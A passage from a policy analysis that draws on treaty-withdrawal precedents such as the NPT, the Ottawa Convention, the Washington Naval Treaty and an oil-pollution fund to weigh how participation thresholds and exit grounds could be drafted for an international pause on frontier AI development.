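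Chains of exits are uncommon, since most departures involve one state with a particular complaint, but they become more likely when a powerful state leaves first. After the United Kingdom left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, eight more states followed: Lithuania in the same year, then New Zealand, France, Portugal, Belgium, Denmark, Greece and, in 2017, Slovakia. The United States had announced its own departure in 1995, taking away a quarter of the budget, but no chain of exits followed that time. The organisation cut its staff and restructured, and Britain and Germany decided to stay because of the reforms. Denmark promised extra money, though both it and Britain were among the states that left about twenty years later.

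The second chain of withdrawals took about five years. Members had time to see whether the organisation still suited them, and nobody gained an advantage by leaving in 2013 instead of 2016. Parties to an AI pause would be under more pressure to decide quickly.

A badly managed exit can also discourage other members from leaving. Many observers expected the British vote to leave the European Union to start a wave of departures, but Britain's trade and investment suffered, and voters elsewhere noticed. But a state that left an AI pause would probably have better models to show within months, which would make leaving look more attractive to the others.

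### What leaving costs the state that leaves

If leaving a treaty seriously damaged a state's reputation, an easy exit clause would be less dangerous, because states would hesitate to use it. *Damaged Relations* (Schmidt 2023) looked for this damage in UN records of 2,579 multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2010. Schmidt found 222 cases in which a state was the first to leave a treaty while the others remained, then compared how often the remaining members and similar outsiders joined other treaties that the departing state already belonged to.

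In the seven years after an exit, the remaining members joined 7.9 percent fewer such treaties, compared with outsiders. For a typical treaty with 25 members, that means about 339 ratifications instead of the 368 Schmidt would otherwise have expected. Outsiders did not change their behaviour, although they also knew about the exit. Schmidt concludes that states react much more to broken commitments they have experienced themselves than to a general reputation for unreliability. The effect was larger when the exit attracted more public attention, and it spread to other areas of co-operation only after exits from economic and security treaties.

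This penalty seems too small to keep a government in an AI pause if it believed that leaving would give it a decisive lead. If two parties dominate the pause and one leaves, the other has the most reason to punish it, but they are each other's main rival and probably sign few agreements together anyway. There is little evidence from arms control, since only 9 of the 222 exits were from security treaties. The records also leave out states that stopped complying without formally withdrawing, so they cannot show whether a state is penalized less for leaving openly than for being caught cheating.

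Schmidt (2024) argues in *Treaty withdrawal and the development of international law* that an exit also pushes the remaining members to reform the treaty so that they can keep co-operating, but that the damaged relations delay negotiations elsewhere. Members of a pause could use a notice period to make such reforms, for example by tightening inspections, if they could do without the departing state.

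### The Paris Agreement

The United States has left the Paris climate agreement twice. President Trump announced the first exit in June 2017, but countries could not give notice until three years after the agreement took effect, and withdrawal took another year after that. The country therefore did not leave until 4 November 2020, and it rejoined under President Biden 107 days later. Trump gave notice again on 27 January 2025, and when the second withdrawal took effect a year later, membership fell from 195 parties to 194.

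No other party had withdrawn by then. Two holdouts, Nicaragua and Syria, joined between the first announcement and the end of 2017. Schmidt notes that the chair of the group of least developed countries called the American decision a betrayal, while other members publicly reaffirmed their commitments.

The Paris Agreement was easy to stay in because each party sets its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. A government that finds its target too expensive can weaken it without leaving. The American exit also gave the other members little reason to leave. The United States produces more than a tenth of the world's greenhouse gases, but those emissions warm members and non-members alike, so no country could have protected itself from them by leaving too.

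*When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?* (Good Authority, 2026) reports survey experiments that Sabrina Arias and Lotem Bassan-Nygate ran in the United States and Argentina. After the second announcement, support for the agreement fell by 9.3 percentage points among the Republicans they had surveyed. In Argentina, news of the American exit had no meaningful effect on support, though the prospect of Argentina itself leaving did reduce it. Arias and Bassan-Nygate think a cascade of withdrawals is unlikely. However, their evidence concerns public opinion, and a government deciding whether to stay in an AI pause would probably give more weight to military advice.

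### The Ottawa Convention

The 1997 Ottawa Convention bans anti-personnel landmines. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving it because of the growing military threat from Russia and Belarus. Two weeks later Finland announced that it also planned to leave. The three Baltic states gave formal notice on 27 June, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. The convention requires six months' notice, so all five had left by 20 February 2026, reducing the membership from 166 states to 161.

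Ukraine also wanted to be free of the ban, but the convention does not let a state complete its withdrawal during an armed conflict. In July 2025 Ukraine instead declared that it was suspending the convention, a step the text does not provide for.

The five states were responding to Russia and not really to one another, although their exits look like a cascade. They all bordered Russia or its ally Belarus and had watched Russia invade Ukraine, and four of them announced their position together. Russia had never joined the convention, so the threat came from outside the agreement, and the five states thought the banned mines would help against it. Leaving allowed Finland to rearm but did not replace the roughly one million mines it had destroyed after joining.

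Most of the other members had no such threat nearby and no reason to leave. Norway also borders Russia, but it stayed. Its foreign minister argued that if countries like Norway weakened their commitment, warring parties elsewhere would find it easier to use mines again. Norway had hosted the negotiations in 1997 and had more invested in the ban than most members. A government's attachment to an agreement can outweigh its exposure to danger, though five of Norway's neighbours in the region decided to leave. The Marshall Islands and Tonga joined that same year.

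### A pause with two dominant parties

No other country left the Paris Agreement after the United States withdrew, but five much smaller states left the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel landmines, in quick succession. Whether staying had become dangerous mattered more than the size of the departing state. Staying in the Paris Agreement had not become dangerous for its members, but the governments near Russia believed that the landmine ban now left them exposed.

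If either the United States or China left an AI pause, the departure itself would put the other in danger. The country that stayed would be bound not to build a technology that its rival was free to build, much as Finland had given up mines while its neighbour remained free to lay them. It could remove that disadvantage by restarting its own development, whereas no member of the Paris Agreement could undo American emissions by leaving. Its main reason to stay would be a belief that a race was more dangerous than falling behind, and its government might hold that belief less firmly once the rival had started.

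Precedents with only two parties are few because the large studies leave them out. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas require at least three members, and they dropped two organisations so small that one member's departure meant the end of the organisation. Schmidt excludes bilateral treaties because the records often do not show which side ended them. The arms control treaties that most resemble a two-party AI pause, on missile defence and intermediate-range missiles, ended as working agreements when the United States withdrew in 2002 and 2019.

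Research on organisations suggests that states whose power is declining are more likely to withdraw, because they expect their bargaining position to get worse, while rising states can wait. In Gan's model of a pause, the leader's margin over the follower shrinks every month. The leader would therefore have a reason to leave early, even if nobody had cheated.

Other members might well stay, because a country with no frontier laboratory gives up little by remaining in a pause and may value the inspections or its seat on the council. If the United States and China left a pause that fifty states had joined, 48 members would remain and the secretariat could go on meeting for years, but the pause would cover hardly any frontier development.

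## Deciding what happens when participation falls below the threshold

If the United States and China left a pause, Article 55 of the Vienna Convention would keep the other members bound. The rule applies "unless the treaty otherwise provides" (United Nations, 1980), so drafters can choose a different one. They can set a minimum number of parties below which everyone's obligations lapse, let any single exit end the agreement, or suspend and restore the obligations as membership changes.

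### An agreement that outlasts its members

A treaty that stays in force however few members remain suits promises that are worth keeping even if no other state keeps them, such as a ban on torture. It works badly when each member's burden grows as others leave, as members of an oil-pollution fund found in the 1990s. The 1971 fund compensated victims of tanker spills with money from companies that received oil in the member states. Its convention set a minimum of only three members. A replacement fund opened in 1996, and members began moving to it. IOPC Funds' *Winding up of the 1971 Fund* (1999) lists 76 members of the old fund in May 1998 and 45 in 1999.

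The few companies still contributing might have been unable to pay for a major spill. Several governments feared that a spill could happen in a member state after the last contributing company had gone. The fund's director therefore urged the remaining members to leave, sent staff to their capitals, and met representatives of 21 of them around a UN meeting in New York.

General treaty law offered no easy way out. A state can invoke a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee it. The director asked two international lawyers, Thomas Mensah and Arthur Watts, whether the shrinking membership qualified. Watts thought the parties had apparently not foreseen the loss of the fund's financial base. Mensah pointed out that every state knew before joining that others might leave and raise its costs. Members of an AI pause would probably have an even weaker case, because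 exit terms in the text would show that they had foreseen exits.

Both lawyers recommended raising the floor, and in September 2000 the members did so. Under the *Protocol of 2000*, the convention would end on the day membership fell below 25, or twelve months after the governing body noted that companies in the remaining states were receiving less than 100 million tonnes of contributing oil, whichever came first. An IOPC Funds record of January 2001 shows that the governing council planned to use the oil test if too few states left in time. It did not have to, because the United Arab Emirates gave notice in May 2001 and its departure a year later left 24 members, according to a later IOPC Funds record. The convention ended for all of them on 24 May 2002, according to the University of Oregon's database of environmental agreements.

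The lapse came twenty months after the protocol. At the pace Anthropic reports, the length of tasks that AI models can complete would double five times in that period. Members of a pause would need to know before the first exits whether they had set the participation threshold too low.

### A fixed floor

The Genocide Convention of 1948 needed twenty parties to enter into force. Under Article XV, it ends if withdrawals leave fewer than sixteen, on the date the last of those withdrawals takes effect. Nobody has to vote or make a finding. Helfer also cites the 1952 convention on women's political rights, which ends if withdrawals leave fewer than six parties. A drafter could copy the wording of either treaty, but neither has come near its minimum, so there is no experience of how such a clause works when many parties are leaving.

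The Genocide Convention also restricts when a state can leave. Its first term was ten years, it now renews every five, and a state has to give notice at least six months before a term ends. Under this timetable, all withdrawals from a pause in a given term would take effect on the same date. If a party gave notice on the last permitted day, the others would be bound for another five years unless enough parties had withdrawn to make the agreement lapse. The participation threshold would then be the only protection for a member that had trusted the others to stay.

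A state's promise not to commit genocide doesn't depend on how many others have made it, so the threshold of sixteen parties matters little there. But many states would join a pause only because of how many others were taking part.

### One exit ends the treaty for everyone

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battle fleets of five powers (UK Foreign Office, *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States*, 1924). It allowed the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons of replacement battleships each, Japan 315,000 tons (60 percent as much), and France and Italy 175,000 tons each. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons.

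Because each limit made sense only in relation to the others, the drafters did not expect the treaty to survive an exit. Under Article XXIII it would run until at least 31 December 1936. Any power could end it on that date or later by giving two years' notice, without stating a reason. One power's notice ended the treaty for all five, which then had to meet in conference within a year of the notice.

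In the preliminary naval talks of 1934, Japan asked for an end to the ratio system and for deep cuts in what it called aggressive warships. It also wanted all the powers to give notice together, which would have made the treaty's end look like a joint decision. None of the others agreed. In *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Saito told Washington that Japan therefore had to act alone, had no intention of expanding its navy and hoped for a fairer treaty. The formal notice, reprinted in *Chronik der Staatsverträge* (1935), is one sentence long and gives no reason.

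The American secretary of state received the notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline for ending the treaty as early as its terms allowed. In *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*, Hull (1934) stressed that the limits would bind everyone for two more years, which left time to negotiate. He also said the United States accepted that nations should be equally secure but disagreed that nations with different defensive needs should have equal fleets.

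The required conference opened in London on 9 December 1935, about three weeks before the deadline, and closed on 26 March 1936, according to the US State Department's *London Naval Conference, 1935*. Japan walked out in January after the others refused to accept naval parity. Britain, France and the United States signed a looser treaty without Japan. The Washington limits ended for all five powers on 31 December 1936, and in November 1937 Japan laid the keel of the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons.

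### Whether the clause caused the collapse

There is good evidence that Japan would have left under any exit rule. Its navy had wanted to end the ratios. The Waikato Times' *Washington Treaty* (1934) described senior officers joyfully sending the news to squadrons and naval bases more than a week before the formal notice. *Naval Treaty*, another contemporary newspaper report, quoted the London *Times* calling the event "none the less grave because it was universally foreseen". A US State Department telegram noted that the expected notice had already changed the scope of the 1934 talks.

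The clause did, however, release four powers that had refused to give notice with Japan, three of which went on to sign new limits among themselves. If the old treaty had continued for the four, they would not have had to start again with a weaker text. But they would also have been bound to the old tonnages while Japan built freely, and the United States and Britain would hardly have accepted that for long. The clause therefore seems to have recorded Japan's departure but caused the other four to lose their limits.

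A rule like this can also discourage exits, because a state that leaves also releases its rivals. Japan gave notice even though doing so freed the United States, which had far more industry and could outbuild it. We can't tell from one case how often the same prospect would stop a less determined government.

The Washington rule would make no difference to a pause between only the United States and China. In a pause with fifty members, it would let a country with two modest data centres release both the United States and China by withdrawing. Any member could threaten to end the pause to win an unrelated concession.

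### A pause that switches off and on

Eighteen American states and the District of Columbia have joined a compact to give their presidential electors to the winner of the national popular vote. They hold 222 of the 270 electoral votes they need (Lopez, 2026, *Virginia joins a national effort to ensure only popular vote winners become president*), and *Farewell to the electoral college?* (PBS News, 2026) reported in November that Democrats now control enough states to supply the rest. Under the text from National Popular Vote, the campaign behind the compact, it governs an election only if its members hold a majority of electoral votes on 20 July of that year. The compact could therefore go dormant if a state left and resume when another joined.

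A pause could test participation every six months. Members would not have to negotiate a new agreement each time participation dipped, and the fixed dates would keep the obligations from switching on and off between tests. But, as with any suspension, a laboratory would keep whatever it had trained while the obligations were suspended. A party might even arrange not to be participating on a test date so that it could train a new model.

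### How one exit can empty a pause

Governments also have private minimums for how many parties must take part, and these can end a pause even without a lapse clause. Suppose ten parties join, and each will stay only if a minimum number remain, including itself. Each party has a different minimum, from 1 to 10. The most committed party has a minimum of 1 and would pause alone, while the party with a minimum of 10 will stay only if nobody leaves. With all ten taking part, every minimum is met.

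Suppose ten parties join a pause, each with a different minimum number of participants it needs to stay, and the most committed party leaves, perhaps after an election. Nine remain, which is too few for the party that needs ten, so it leaves too. That leaves eight, which is too few for the party that needs nine. The departures continue until only the party that needs two remains, and then it leaves. The other nine would have been willing to continue if the first had stayed.

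The sociologist Mark Granovetter used the same kind of arithmetic in 1978 to explain why one crowd can riot while a similar one does not. Here, the most reluctant member does the least harm by leaving, because nobody else needed all ten, although a drafter would naturally worry about that member most. If the party that needs five leaves first, the five with higher minimums follow one by one and the four with lower minimums stay.

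A small change in one party's minimum can prevent the collapse. If the party that needed ten participants needs only nine, the most committed party can leave and the other nine will stay. If the party with a minimum of two also leaves, eight remain, so both parties that need nine leave, and the rest follow until nobody is left. After two departures, all eight remaining parties would stay only if the two that left were the ones that needed nine.

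Intelligence agencies could hardly detect a difference that small, so nobody could predict with confidence which kind of pause they had joined. Governments may not know their own minimums until somebody leaves. Chains of exits are historically uncommon, which suggests that most agreements have more slack than this example. However, most of those agreements did not concern a race.

### What a formal floor adds

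The original ten parties have minimums from 1 to 10. If their agreement says the pause lapses when fewer than nine parties remain, every party's minimum becomes at least nine, even if it would have stayed with fewer, because with eight parties left there is no pause to stay in. The table shows how many parties are still bound once the departures stop.

| Minimum of the first party to leave | Parties still bound, no floor | Parties still bound, floor of nine |
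|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 0 |
| 9 | 8 | 0 |
| 10 | 9 | 9 |

Suppose the party that needs nine participants withdraws first. The party that needs ten then withdraws too, with or without the lapse clause. The other eight would continue the pause if there were no clause, but the clause releases them all. They could agree on a new pause, but each would have to negotiate while wondering whether the others had already restarted development.

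The floor may still have been worthwhile if the more cautious parties would not have joined without it. But a clause can give them much the same protection without releasing everyone else. Article 42 of the 1971 oil convention applied when one state's departure would significantly raise the contributions of the rest. In the text on i-law, a legal database, any other state could then leave on the same date as the first if it gave at least 120 days' notice. In the ten-party pause, if one party left, a similar clause would let the party that needs ten members leave too, while the other eight stayed bound.

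But such a right makes each party decide by the deadline without knowing what the others will do, so a nervous government may give notice just to be safe. Letting parties cancel a notice before it takes effect would reduce the harm. Parties could also declare their minimums when they join, so that everyone could see which withdrawals would take participation below another party's minimum, though each would have a reason to overstate its own to press the others to stay.

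### Separate numbers for starting and ending

A pause can have different participation thresholds for taking effect and for lapsing. The Genocide Convention took effect with twenty parties and would lapse if fewer than sixteen remained. The 1971 oil convention needed eight states to take effect and, under its original terms, would lapse if fewer than three remained.

If a pause needs as many parties to continue as it needed to start, and it starts with the minimum, any member can threaten to end it by leaving. If it starts with nine parties and lapses below seven, it can lose two and continue. The higher starting number reassures governments that they will not be pausing with only a few others, and the lower floor prevents any one of the nine from ending the pause by leaving alone. However, a government that joined as one of nine may become one of seven, which it might never have accepted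 at the start. A right to withdraw when another party does would help that government more than a higher floor, because a higher floor would also release the six parties that were content to continue.

Finke recommends no minimum number of parties. His proposed agreement among the NATO countries and China would run for five years and allow individual parties to withdraw after extraordinary events. Without a minimum, Article 55 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties would apply, so the agreement would remain in force for the NATO countries even if China left.

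### Counting parties or computing power

If the threshold counts only parties, a country with one small data centre counts as much as the United States. The oil fund's members avoided this by counting oil as well as countries. Their convention could take effect only after at least eight countries had joined and companies in those countries had received at least 750 million tons of contributing oil in the previous year. The popular-vote compact counts electoral votes, which gives large US states more weight.

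In a hypothetical pause with ten parties, one has 60 percent of the members' AI computing power, another has 20 percent, and the other eight share the remaining 20 percent. With a floor of eight parties, the two largest could leave and the pause would formally continue, although it would cover only a fifth of the original computing power. With a floor of 70 percent of that computing power, all eight small parties could leave without ending the pause, but the largest could end it alone. The computing-power floor better reflects who can keep frontier development paused.

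However, computing power is harder to count than parties, because chips can change hands or sit in undeclared buildings. The oil fund relied on reports from its members, and the oil test took effect only after a governing body had formally noted the result. A pause would need inspectors to supply the figures, and a party that wanted the pause to end could dispute them.

The drafter also has to choose whether to set the threshold as a fixed amount or as a share of the world total. The oil fund's limit of 100 million tonnes was a fixed amount, which worked because the world's oil trade does not double every year or two. A fixed amount of computing power would soon mean very little. A share stays meaningful, but it can fall even if no member leaves, because countries outside the pause are building data centres. That may be a good reason for a lapse, since a growing outsider is the danger that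 Finke wants members to be able to answer. But a threshold based on share would also let an outsider end the pause by buying enough chips.

Using both counts, as the oil fund's members did, catches more cases in which a pause has stopped working, but it also creates more ways for the pause to end. If falling below either floor is enough to end the pause, the drafter should set both fairly low.

### Naming the parties a pause cannot do without

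A drafter can name the members whose departure ends the pause instead of setting a minimum number. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty comes close to this, because it cannot enter into force until certain named states have joined. It has no clause on what happens if one of them later leaves, but the legal scholar Mark Villiger, whom Helfer quotes, thinks one can assume that the treaty would end. Most drafters of an AI pause would want the agreement to state the result explicitly.

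The test-ban treaty also shows the drawback of requiring particular states to ratify. States adopted it in 1996, but it is still not in force because some of the required states have not ratified it. Any one of them can keep it from taking effect for everyone else by delaying ratification.

For a pause, the list would almost certainly contain the United States and China. Naming them would add little to their power, since neither is likely to stay paused for long once the other has left. It would also remove the power that the Washington rule gives small members. A longer list is harder to justify. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, so its exit could undermine limits on production, but tightening controls on buyers might be a better response than ending the pause.

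### Time to replace a party that leaves

A lapse clause can take effect at once, as in the Genocide Convention, or after a grace period. The oil fund's members used both. Their agreement would end immediately if too few states remained, and after twelve months if the remaining states accounted for too little oil. During an AI pause, a grace period would give the remaining parties time to recruit another member or persuade the departing one to stay. Persuasion has a reasonable chance, since states have carried out only about one in ten of their threats to leave international organisations.

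Recruitment can replace only some members. A country with a few data centres could bring membership back up to the required number, but no country could replace the United States or China. If either gave notice, the grace period would be useful mainly for bargaining with it.

When the grace period starts matters as much as how long it lasts. If it starts when a party leaves, the others stay bound while that party is free to train any model, and the most cautious governments would refuse such terms. If it starts when the party gives notice, the grace period and the notice period can run at the same time. With six months' notice and five months' grace, for example, the remaining parties would know whether the pause was about to lapse a month before the departing party could restart.

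The drafter must also settle what happens if nobody has replaced the missing party by the end of the grace period. An automatic lapse spares governments the trouble the oil fund's members had in ending a treaty that had stopped working. But it can also release parties that want to continue, as in the ten-party example. A clause could address both problems by ending the pause at that point except among parties that have declared they will stay. Each declaration could take effect only if a stated number of other parties made the same one, so that no government would have to promise to pause alone.

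## Defining the grounds on which a party may leave

Besides setting a participation threshold, the drafter has to decide what reasons, if any, a party needs to leave. Arms control negotiators have usually used a supreme-interests clause. The best-known example is Article X of the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The treaty recognises five members as nuclear-weapon states and commits the others not to acquire nuclear weapons.

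### What Article X requires

Article X gives each party, as a matter of national sovereignty, the right to leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject have put its country's supreme interests in jeopardy. A withdrawing party must give three months' notice to all other parties and the UN Security Council, and the notice must describe the events.

Most of this wording comes from the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Its exit article, which appears in Hansard (1963), the record of the British Parliament, required three months' notice to the other parties but no explanation. The NPT's drafters added the requirements to notify the Security Council and to state reasons for leaving.

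Nielsen and Simpson (2004), in *The NPT Withdrawal Clause and its Negotiating History*, trace the clause to an American proposal. US officials said they needed it to get the treaty through the Senate. Soviet negotiators thought it unnecessary, since a sovereign state can always leave, and worried that written conditions would suggest otherwise. The final text looks like a compromise because it puts the sovereign right first and the conditions after it.

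Other states can check some of the requirements, but the departing state judges the most important ones alone.

| Requirement | Who can test it |
|---|---|
| Notice to all parties and the Security Council | Any state, from the record |
| Three months' wait | Any state, from the calendar |
| A statement describing the events | Any state can see whether one exists |
| The events happened and relate to the treaty's subject | Other states can dispute this, but no one has the power to settle it |
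| The events were extraordinary and jeopardised supreme interests | The departing state alone |

Having to state reasons limits this discretion a little. Nielsen and Simpson cite the treaty lawyer Anthony Aust, who argued that a state required to give grounds must at least have some. A weak explanation also gives other governments something specific to reject.

Several governments tried to change the withdrawal terms. Egypt wanted to allow withdrawal only if a party had broken the treaty or an outside state was supplying nuclear weapons to another. Nigeria wanted a state to be able to leave if others' refusal to join threatened its security, and Brazil wanted to include circumstances that had not yet arisen. Romania objected to having to give reasons at all. The United States and the Soviet Union deliberately kept the wording vague, which let West Germany and Italy assume they could leave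 if NATO dissolved.

Lawyers disagree about what the Security Council can do once it receives a withdrawal notice. Nielsen and Simpson conclude that it can review and judge the reasons but cannot veto the withdrawal. In *The Right to Withdraw from the NPT* (2005), Bunn and Rhinelander argue that it can delay or prevent a withdrawal that threatens international peace. Bunn had served on the American delegation that negotiated the treaty. Their best evidence comes from the negotiations, where Brazil complained that notifying the Council would restrict withdrawal and the Soviet representative defended the requirement by citing the Council's responsibility for peace and security.

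However, the UN Charter gives the Security Council that responsibility regardless of Article X. The article mainly gives the Council early warning and three months to act, and any of the Council's five permanent members can still block a decision.

### North Korea's two notices

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 and gave notice of withdrawal on 12 March 1993. According to a British minister's statement in Hansard's *North Korea*, it had two reasons: Team Spirit, a joint military exercise by the United States and South Korea, and a request for special inspections from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that members are not diverting nuclear material to weapons.

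On 1 April the governments of Russia, Britain and the United States, the treaty's official custodians, questioned whether North Korea's stated reasons for withdrawing were extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject. Their statement, circulated in *Letter dated 2 April 1993 addressed to the Secretary-General* (Batsanov, Weston and Ledogar, 1993), urged North Korea to retract its notice but did not declare it invalid. The Security Council could agree only to call on North Korea to admit inspectors, because China would not support anything stronger.

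The United States then offered to negotiate. On 11 June, a day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, North Korea suspended it but did not return to ordinary membership. In April 1994 its foreign ministry claimed a "unique status" because the country had only suspended its exit, and objected to full inspections on that basis (DPRK Foreign Ministry, 1994). The IAEA rejected the claim.

A deal with the United States in October 1994 restrained North Korea's production of plutonium. It broke down in late 2002 after Washington accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. That December North Korea cut the IAEA's seals and ordered the agency's inspectors out. On 10 January 2003 it declared that its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) was taking effect automatically and immediately. It blamed American hostility and denied any intention of making nuclear weapons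 (Acronym Institute, *North Korea Announces Withdrawal from NPT, January 10*).

North Korea argued that it had only one day of notice left to serve because it had served the rest in 1993, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *No Breakthrough in North Korean Nuclear Crisis* (2003). Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, replied that a withdrawal takes three months, so North Korea's would take effect on 10 April. On 12 February 2003 the IAEA's board voted 31 to none, with Russia and Cuba abstaining, to refer the case to the Security Council, which passed it to a group of experts. China and Russia blocked a statement that the United States wanted, and 10 April passed without a decision. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon three years later.

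Governments have never settled whether North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). In *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT* (2003), the Center for Nonproliferation Studies expected North Korea's membership to end on 10 April that year. But according to Finke, the United Nations does not accept the withdrawal as legitimate, and the United States regards North Korea as violating the treaty.

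North Korea's nuclear status was still disputed in late 2026. In September, the IAEA's annual conference reaffirmed that North Korea cannot be a nuclear-weapon state under the NPT (The Korea Times, *N. Korea rejects IAEA resolution, vows to maintain nuclear force*, 2026). Later that month, a North Korean minister told the UN General Assembly that the country's nuclear status was permanently fixed in both law and fact (The Korea Times, *Senior NK diplomat says nuclear status can never be reversed*, 2026). A South Korean official said that China has never used language recognising that status (Kim, *Chinese Embassy reiterates support for Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty regarding North Korea*, 2026).

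North Korea could argue that it had only one day of notice left to serve because Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not cover suspended notices. An AI pause agreement should let a party cancel its notice of withdrawal, since that can end a crisis, but a party that gives notice again should have to serve the whole period. Otherwise a government could cancel on the last day and from then on be able to leave with a day's notice.

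The vague grounds probably mattered less. Bunn and Rhinelander believe that most, if not all, of the Security Council's permanent members thought North Korea's reasons inadequate. The members failed to act because they disagreed about what to do, and a stricter definition of "extraordinary events" would not have changed that.

### Iran's threats to leave

Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and UN sanctions returned that September under a mechanism linked to the 2015 nuclear deal. Iranian politicians have repeatedly threatened to leave the NPT since then, but Iran was still a party in late November 2026.

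In September 2026 a member of parliament, Hossein-Ali Haji-Deligani, submitted an urgent bill to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, arguing that after two rounds of attacks membership brought Iran only harm. Vetogate's *مقترح برلماني إيراني للانسحاب من معاهدة عدم انتشار الأسلحة النووية* (2026) also quotes Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani of the parliament's national security committee, who said that Iran would stay, on instructions from more senior officials. He thought Iran should leave once it has a nuclear weapon, and that even discussing withdrawal before then could be damaging.

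On 1 November Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said that Iran could leave the NPT if hostilities resumed, according to Sputnik's *Iran Could Withdraw From NPT if Hostilities Resume* (2026). On 23 November a foreign ministry spokesman said that Iran had made no decision, according to Sputnik's *伊朗外交部：伊朗目前仍是《不扩散核武器条约》缔约国，尚未决定退出* (2026). The chair of the parliament's security committee said that parliament could quickly pass a law to withdraw once the leadership decided, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Fars* (2026).

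Iran would have a better case under Article X than North Korea did. An attack on nuclear sites under international inspection is extraordinary and clearly related to the treaty's subject, and one of the attackers, the United States, is a party to the treaty. But the IAEA's board has found that Iran broke its inspection agreement, so leaving could be a way to escape the inspectors. Article X has no procedure for handling a state that has both a good reason and a bad motive for leaving.

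The full membership would be a poor judge of such a case. The NPT's four-week review conference ended without agreement on 22 May 2026. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the United States insisted on a sentence singling out Iran, while Iran objected that the final draft no longer condemned the attacks on Iranian facilities.

In 2004 Germany proposed that a state should lose its right to leave the NPT while it is, or is alleged to be, breaking the treaty. This would stop a cheating state from leaving lawfully once inspectors became suspicious, but the word "alleged" would let any rival block a withdrawal by making an accusation. To prevent this, a similar rule in an AI pause would have to depend on a finding by inspectors.

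A pause could put a party in the position of Iran, whose monitored nuclear sites were bombed. Under the draft treaty on superintelligence, the other parties would know where each member's monitored chip facilities were. If a rival bombed or sabotaged them, the victim would have a strong case for leaving even though nobody had trained a forbidden model.

### The American exit from the ABM Treaty

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. Its exit clause used the same supreme-interests wording, but required six months' notice and gave the Security Council no role. President George W. Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001, and the treaty ended on 13 June 2002. Two days later the United States began building silos for interceptor missiles in Alaska.

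Bush said publicly, in a statement Finke quotes, that the ABM Treaty "hinders our government's ability to develop ways to protect our people" from missile attacks by terrorists or hostile states. He also pointed to the changes since the collapse of the Soviet Union and did not rely on any Russian breach. The Cold War had been over for a decade, so the phrase "extraordinary events" fit only loosely. Even so, Bunn and Rhinelander, who read the NPT clause strictly, consider the ABM withdrawal lawful. If the departing state decides whether its own grounds qualify, almost any serious reason is enough.

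President Vladimir Putin called the US decision to leave the ABM Treaty a mistake but said that it did not threaten Russia's security. On 14 June 2002, the day after the treaty ended, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, a 1993 agreement to eliminate land-based missiles with multiple warheads. START II had never entered into force, and the Russian parliament had made its approval conditional on the ABM Treaty surviving. The two governments had still signed a separate treaty in May 2002 to reduce their deployed warheads.

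The exit was orderly partly because the date was clear and Russia had no reason to suspect a hidden violation. It also put little immediate pressure on Russia's security, because Russia had far more missiles than the planned defences could stop. A country whose rival left an AI pause might have no comparable reserve. Russia's response shows that one exit can end a commitment in another agreement. If the parties to a pause tied it to deals on chip exports, for example, they might lose both.

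### Two exits to test the alternatives

The drafter of an AI pause could let parties leave without giving a reason, let each party judge whether its own reasons are sufficient, list the events that justify leaving, or have a technical body review a party's stated reasons. Two hypothetical exits help to compare these options. In the pretextual exit, a country's laboratories find a much cheaper way to train models. Its government wants to use the method before anyone else does, so it announces that a rival's military exercise has jeopardised the country's supreme interests. In the justified exit, a country learns that a rival has trained a model above the agreed limit in a hidden data centre.

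| Grounds for leaving | Pretextual exit | Justified exit |
|---|---|---|
| No reasons needed | Lawful, with no need for a pretext | Lawful |
| Self-judged | Lawful, but others can dispute the explanation | Lawful |
| Closed list of events | Unlawful, unless the country can stage or invent a listed event | Lawful if the drafters foresaw the event |
| Review by a technical body | Unlawful if the reviewers reject the claim | Lawful if the country can prove its case |

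Under free exit, a country needs no reason to leave, so it has no need to accuse another member of cheating. A false accusation could damage a pause more than the departure itself, because other members might believe it and restart their own development. The drawback is that the other members may not find out what the country wanted. Japan gave no reason in 1934, but everyone already knew its reason.

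Self-judged grounds are only slightly stricter. Finke recommends them but rates them low for accuracy and for how easily others can verify them. The requirement that events relate to the subject of the agreement would exclude little, because governments could connect AI to a military exercise, a trade dispute or a fall in employment.

North Korea is the only country that has invoked Article X since the NPT took effect in 1970, but this may be only weak evidence that countries rarely abuse self-judged grounds. Most NPT members never had a serious nuclear weapons programme to go back to, whereas the countries that matter most in an AI pause would have laboratories ready to restart.

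### What a closed list could contain

Negotiators of the 1963 test-ban treaty discussed a closed list of three grounds for leaving: a party had broken the treaty, a country outside it had set off a nuclear explosion that threatened the departing state's security, or nobody could tell who had set off an explosion. The Soviet Union did not want to name potential nuclear states such as China, and the phrase "extraordinary events" let the negotiators refer to them indirectly.

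All three grounds have close equivalents in an AI pause. A party could leave after a verified breach, or after a country outside the pause reached the limit on training. The equivalent of an unexplained explosion is a powerful model that appears online without any sign of who trained it. Developers can release a model anonymously, and inspectors might need months to trace it. If the list covered only proven breaches, members would be unable to leave in the meantime.

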